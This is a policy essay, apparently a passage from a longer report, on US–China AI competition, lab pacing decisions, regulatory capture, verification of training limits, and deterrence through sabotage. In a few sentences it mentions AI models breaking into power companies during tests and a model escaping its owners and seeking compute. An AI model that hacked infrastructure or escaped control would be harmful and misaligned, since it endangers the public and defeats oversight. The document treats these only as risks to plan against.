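Most of these decisions would probably have been the same if every Chinese laboratory had closed, although people often explain them by pointing to China. OpenAI's competitor clause applies to any frontier developer. Anthropic's closest competitors were American when it dropped its promise to pause, and it cited competition in general and the lack of regulation. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. American regulators could help American companies slow down without China's agreement.

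The lengths of the delays also suggest that companies are responding more to American competitors than to China. Six weeks is a small part of a lead of several months over China, and the AI Futures Project expects a delay of that length to set progress back by only a few days. A company worried mainly about China could therefore delay for longer than one worried that an American competitor might release a better model next month. Because American companies are close to one another, a company that delays alone could fall behind the others while the country still leads China.

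China matters more to what governments do. Trump and House Speaker Johnson cite it when they oppose limits on AI development, and Amodei cites it to explain why democracies can't stop altogether. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Amodei's November essay still treats the American advantage as large enough for reasonable precautions. The employees' letter also fits this division, because the employees wanted the government to make pacing an international effort rather than leave it to individual companies.

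Commercial competition can also improve safety. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Amodei admits that this works better for a leading company.

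Recent decisions about outside evaluators give this some support. Anthropic began giving evaluators nearly the same access as employees in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, but it had also just signed an accord that called for outside auditors and was under pressure after its own accidents. Mowshowitz likes the effect on recruitment but objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its standards are far too low. Practices that help to attract researchers may spread this way, but one that would delay everyone's next model for a year probably won't.

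#### China as an argument against regulation

Alexander accuses industry leaders of talking about the race with China when they want to avoid regulation, then selling China advanced technology when it is profitable. One test of this accusation is whether people who cite competition with China to oppose safety rules also support limits on selling it chips. Alexander cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, about 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if the American government allowed the chip sales then under discussion.

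By the method used in the table, a fall from ten times to twice would erase about 70% of the lead, while a 2% rise in training costs would erase less than 1%. Anyone concerned mainly with the lead therefore has far more reason to worry about chip sales than about the safety laws Alexander was discussing. He singles out Sacks, who strongly opposed safety regulation while working to loosen chip controls.

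Those numbers make the two positions hard to reconcile, but Sacks may still be sincere. Someone who believes that controls push China to make its own chips could support sales to preserve the lead. Alexander thinks China will make its own chips anyway, and Beijing's later refusal of the H200 suggests he was right. Nvidia has a more obvious motive, since it earns money from the sales.

Competition with China is also a better argument against some rules than others. It is a serious objection to stopping American development for a year, because Chinese laboratories could catch up, but it gives almost no reason to oppose whistleblower protections or accident reporting. Strict security rules could even lengthen the American lead by making models harder to steal, though Krishnan replies that the companies already guard their models closely and that theft doesn't seem to be driving Chinese progress.

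### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its advantage, for example by securing rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks made this charge against the legislation that Amodei proposed in November. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier companies, let the government block dangerous training or releases, and impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

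The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, it has a reputation for safety that strict rules would make more valuable, and it has already paid for many of the practices it wants to make compulsory. It also wants the government to restrict Chinese laboratories, some of which sell cheaper models that compete with its own.

But several parts of the proposal are not what a company seeking protection would normally ask for. Such companies tend to want one national rule and less liability. Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he says that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. A waiting period would also hurt frontier companies such as Anthropic the most, and give those behind them time to catch up.

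The effect on newcomers would depend on the details of the rules. A company that spends billions on a training run can easily afford $25 million for testing, but that bill could ruin a start-up. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Lawmakers could do this by applying the rules only above a high threshold of spending or capability. If Anthropic then lobbied to lower that threshold so that the rules covered small competitors, the charge of regulatory capture would be much stronger.

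The same criticism can be made of the White House accord. Under it, six of the industry's largest companies meet to set the standards outsiders will use to judge them, and no regulator can overrule the companies. Sacks welcomed this arrangement.

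## Whether mutual restraint could be agreed and checked

The White House accord covers six American companies and no Chinese ones. Most people in this debate would accept a limit on both countries if they could trust it. Amodei would support a verifiable global pause, Scott Alexander prefers one to his own fallback plan, and the AI Futures Project wants America to stop first to get one. The success of such a limit depends largely on whether each country could verify the other's compliance.

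### What has to be visible

Inspectors can look for a forbidden activity or for the materials it requires. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on tracking materials, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium and both are hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors know how much missing material they must be able to detect.

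Inspectors have to discover a breach early enough for other countries to respond. American negotiators wanted the 2015 nuclear deal to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Inspectors who took a month to notice a breach would have given other governments 11 months to act, but a weapon that took two weeks to make would be finished before they noticed.

Checks can deter cheating without catching every violation. If a state gains g by cheating undetected and loses c if caught, cheating brings an expected loss once the chance of getting caught exceeds g/(g + c). That threshold is 50% if the gain and the penalty are equal, but 91% if the gain is ten times the penalty. Some governments may see superintelligence as a gain that large.

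Checks also reassure the side that is holding back. In one version of Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt, a country had to be about 86% sure of its rival's restraint before holding back itself. If it starts out 50% sure, and inspectors who would catch 80% of cheats find nothing, it should become about 83% sure, which isn't quite enough. If the inspectors would catch 90%, its confidence should rise to 91%, which is enough.

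### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention binds 189 states but has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections when governments negotiated the treaty. The United States didn't insist on them, because it had already given up its own biological weapons and doubted that inspectors would find hidden ones.

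That doubt was reasonable, because a plant that makes vaccines or biological pesticides can use the same fermenters as one that makes anthrax. A culture small enough to fit in a vial can also grow into a large stock within weeks, so a state needs no stockpile until shortly before an attack. Around 2000, a Pentagon team built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market, to see whether it could be done. The team made about a kilogram of a harmless relative of anthrax.

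UN inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had far greater powers than any treaty is likely to give inspectors, yet it took them until 1995 to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. Iraq had passed off its main germ factory, Al Hakam, as an animal feed plant. The inspectors made progress by tracing materials through trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use.

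#### The failed talks of 2001

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol for checking compliance. The 2001 draft, about 200 pages long, would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain vaccine plants. An international body would have visited some of these facilities at random, and any member could have asked it to investigate a suspicious site or outbreak.

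In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support the draft. The Bush administration argued that visits could expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets without catching cheats, who could work at undeclared sites. Russian officials had already toured American drug plants under a 1992 agreement between America, Britain and Russia, while Russia's military laboratories stayed closed.

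The protocol would have made cheating harder, even though the administration was probably right that a careful cheat could have passed the visits. A state that could no longer use its declared laboratories would need separate buildings and staff, and each extra employee might defect. The West learned the scale of the Soviet breach from defectors.

The United States also had biodefence projects to hide, some of which other governments might have considered breaches of the convention. The New York Times revealed several of them, including the Nevada plant, in September 2001. China, Iran and several other states were also an obstacle, because they wanted the protocol to weaken export controls on biological equipment. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

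#### Where the talks stand

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group in 2022, which is due to make recommendations on seven subjects, including verification, to a review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, the group had only five negotiating days left, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to follow new science but remained far apart on transfers of biological materials and technology. Some states wanted easier access, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse.

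When the group met again in December, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told it that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). President Trump had told the UN in September 2025 that America would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. That was a major change from America's position in 2001, but he didn't explain how the system would work.

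Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover threats that AI makes possible, as well as threats to agriculture and equipment. This would make inspection harder, because inspectors would have to understand more kinds of laboratory and some of the evidence would be on computers.

Governments could still agree to declare more of their work and to let foreign scientists visit. That would help honest states reassure one another, but it would give little warning of a secret programme.

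### AI training

Frontier AI is easier to monitor than biology because training it takes so much equipment. A hundred thousand H100 chips, Nvidia's leading product of 2023, draw about 140 megawatts including cooling and other equipment, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A site that size is visible in satellite images and electricity contracts. The supply chain is also narrow, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

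| | Dangerous biology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors would look for | Particular experiments and germs | Very large training runs |
| Scarce materials | Few, since most equipment has ordinary uses | Advanced chips from a handful of makers |
| Size of the site | One room to a small factory | Halls of computers using tens or hundreds of megawatts |
| Time from breach to danger | Weeks, for a stock of a known germ | Months for a large run, but hours to copy a finished model |

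The simplest proposal is a register of chips. Each advanced chip would be registered when it left the factory, and inspectors would later check that a sample of chips were at their registered addresses. Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted computer nearby could also help to prove where the chip is. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away.

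Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips and examine the cables between them. Training one large model across many chips usually requires very fast connections, while answering users' questions can be done with slower ones. Limiting the connections might therefore let a country keep using its AI while making it harder to train a better model.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to monitor AI training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, then repeat short stretches of the recorded training to see whether the results matched the fingerprints.

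The sample could be fairly small. If a country secretly used 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 registered chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been used for it. But the fingerprints need hardware that the owner can't tamper with, and each country would have to be confident that the inspectors weren't stealing its models.

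The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would go further than a register by monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and banning training runs above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach that limit, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could not easily exceed it.

#### Hidden chips and better methods

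A register cannot track chips that were never entered on it. The $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would contain about 60,000 chips at $40,000 each. At 40% of their top speed, 60,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's SB 53 starts to apply, in about seven weeks. They would need some 84 megawatts, so spies would have a reasonable chance of finding them, though perhaps not before the run finished. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need only 14 megawatts but would take nearly ten months to finish the same run.

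China also makes its own chips, so a complete register would require inspectors in Chinese factories. Beijing would have to agree to that, and would presumably ask for the same in Taiwan and the United States.

Better training methods are a harder problem because inspectors have nothing to count. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, in four years a developer could match a model forbidden today using a 64th of the computing power. A fixed limit on computing power would gradually stop working, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research on AI methods, which is about as hard to check as research on germs.

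An agreement that limited only large training runs might also achieve little, because other research would continue, as it will during Anthropic's six-week delay.

These checks look good enough to support a limit on the largest training runs for a few years, if both governments wanted one. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be much harder to check, and checking it would rely increasingly on spies and whistleblowers.

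### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the September trade talks included the first AI dialogue under that arrangement (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

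At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

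Trump did not want to go much further. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Within days of Xi's departure, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced the accord with American companies (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

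Bessent was more positive in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Chinese state news agency's account gave the general aims of the two countries' dialogue but left out the testing (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

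A week later the governments still hadn't said who would staff the incident channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared rules, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If a Chinese model broke into an American power company during a test, a quick and believable message from Beijing might prevent retaliation. The summer's break-ins by American models make this scenario realistic. But neither country could use the channel to find out whether the other was secretly training a stronger model.

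Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The disputes over AI chips remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

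Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets after a few seconds is "involved", and no foreign inspector could easily find out how long the officer had looked.

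BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's report, goes further than the other accounts. It also reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without discussing what the term meant. Any limit on building it would need a definition both governments accepted.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

An agreement might hold with weaker checks if both countries gained from it every year. In the model by Stafford and Trager, two states do AI research, and one starts with more discoveries than the other. Research costs money in each period and brings some chance of a discovery and of an accident that hurts both states. Each discovery is useful in itself and might also produce "transformative AI", which ends the race. In every later period, the winner gains and the loser is harmed.

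Under the pact, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them never changes. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying to develop it. Accidents are half as frequent as in a race, because only one state is experimenting.

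The pact enforces itself when both states prefer it to a race, and whether they do often depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather try to win. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader no longer worries enough about it to keep sharing.

Higher stakes can make the pact easier to sustain. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing in this example to a quarter, no size of gap sustained the pact, because the leader no longer feared a race enough. Large everyday benefits from AI make the pact harder to sustain, because they tempt the laggard to do its own research and the leader to keep its discoveries to itself. If those benefits are very large, no pact can prevent a race.

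Offering the laggard money instead fails in some cases where sharing knowledge works. A laggard that takes money and stops its research falls further behind every year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. If the leader shares knowledge, the laggard stays close enough to restart the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

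Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do research in secret. It may still prefer to be honest if transformative AI is many discoveries away, or if accidents are common and very harmful, partly because an accident would reveal the secret research. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader has to share discoveries on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but after a long run of bad luck the leader may have none to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

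One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without these weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had thought could build a bomb within ten years. The objecting countries accepted inspections after the treaty also promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now make nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Alliances deserve part of the credit for keeping that number low, and some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek a bomb.

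This bargain is hard to imagine for frontier AI at present. China would have to let America reach transformative AI first, which is close to the permanent second place that Salib expects China to refuse. America would have to share some of the knowledge that Anthropic wants Congress to stop Chinese companies from copying. A reactor is also fairly easy to tell from a bomb, but the same general AI model can plan hospital shifts and look for flaws in military software.

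A smaller bargain seems more plausible, in which America shares safety methods and medical AI in return for limits on automated AI research, checked by inspectors. The dispute over technology transfers at the Biological Weapons Convention talks is already partly about such an exchange. Many poorer countries want vaccines and laboratory technology in return for accepting more scrutiny.

### Threatening sabotage

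In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a state saw a rival close to building AI that could dominate it, it would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

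A state would first sabotage a rival's AI project quietly, using spies to spoil a training run or hackers to damage a data centre's equipment. It would bomb the data centre only if milder methods failed. If every government expected this, none would gain by rushing for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, and to build large data centres away from cities. Katzke and Futerman see the danger of attack as a reason not to enter the race.

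The threat of sabotage is useful to a country that holds back, because making it requires spies and hackers rather than a superintelligence project. But few countries have spies and hackers good enough to use against the United States or China.

The Lowy Institute's article argues that deterrence fails when the prize is this large, because each government has a reason to release an unfinished system first. This problem is serious if the release happens quickly, but less so if the last stage takes many months and thousands of people, because the rival then has time to notice.

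The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that detection may be the weakest part of the plan. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that China is making a dash for superintelligence, and that American intelligence would raise the alarm in 90% of real cases, but also in 10% of years without one. Only about a third of alarms would then be real. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually attack a country that had done nothing unusual and might have nuclear weapons.

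Supporters can reply that deterrence has always operated on uncertain evidence, and that a state might draw one clear line, such as handing all AI research over to AI. But AI already does a growing share of that research, so a company could approach the line a few percentage points at a time.

Sabotage might also merely delay a project. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret effort. Bombing a site doesn't erase what its researchers know, and a developer can keep copies of a model in several places. A delay could still be useful if the two governments used it to negotiate, though the attack would make negotiating harder.

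### Defences that need no agreement

A country can also reduce the harm that a rival's technology could do to it, for example by cleaning the air in offices and stockpiling masks. These measures do not threaten other countries. Jervis thought the security dilemma eased when states could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and when defence was easier than attack.

Suppose each infected person passes a new disease to three others, and each round of infection takes five days. Detecting it 15 days earlier, or three rounds sooner, would mean about 1/27 as many new cases. If masks and cleaner air then prevented 70% of infections, each case would lead to 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak would shrink.

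Vaccines are slower. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete its trials won approval 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and the international vaccine fund CEPI wants to cut that to 100 days. Governments can prepare in advance for a known threat. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, so a release like the Soviet one near Aralsk would now be much less dangerous to Americans.

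Masks, air filters and outbreak detection are less likely than vaccine research to look like preparation for an attack, so a government that wants to reassure its rivals should spend on those first.

The nearest equivalent protections against AI are more secure software and less dependence on software. Power and water companies can fix known flaws, separate their control systems from the internet and keep staff who can run the equipment by hand. These measures would limit the damage from Chinese hackers and from a Chinese model that had escaped its owners. Companies that rent out computing power can check who their customers are, which would make it harder for an escaped model to find somewhere to run.

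In the invented comparison near the start, a country that abstained faced a 6% risk of disaster from its rival. If defences stopped half of those disasters from reaching the country, its risk would fall to 3%, almost as low as in the most favourable case for building.

Stopping half may be within reach for pandemics. Nobody knows how to do anything similar against a superintelligence, which might find ways around defences designed by people. Defences also do little to preserve a country's say. A country with excellent filters and well-protected power stations could still find that others had written the rules for AI and that it had to buy the technology on their terms.
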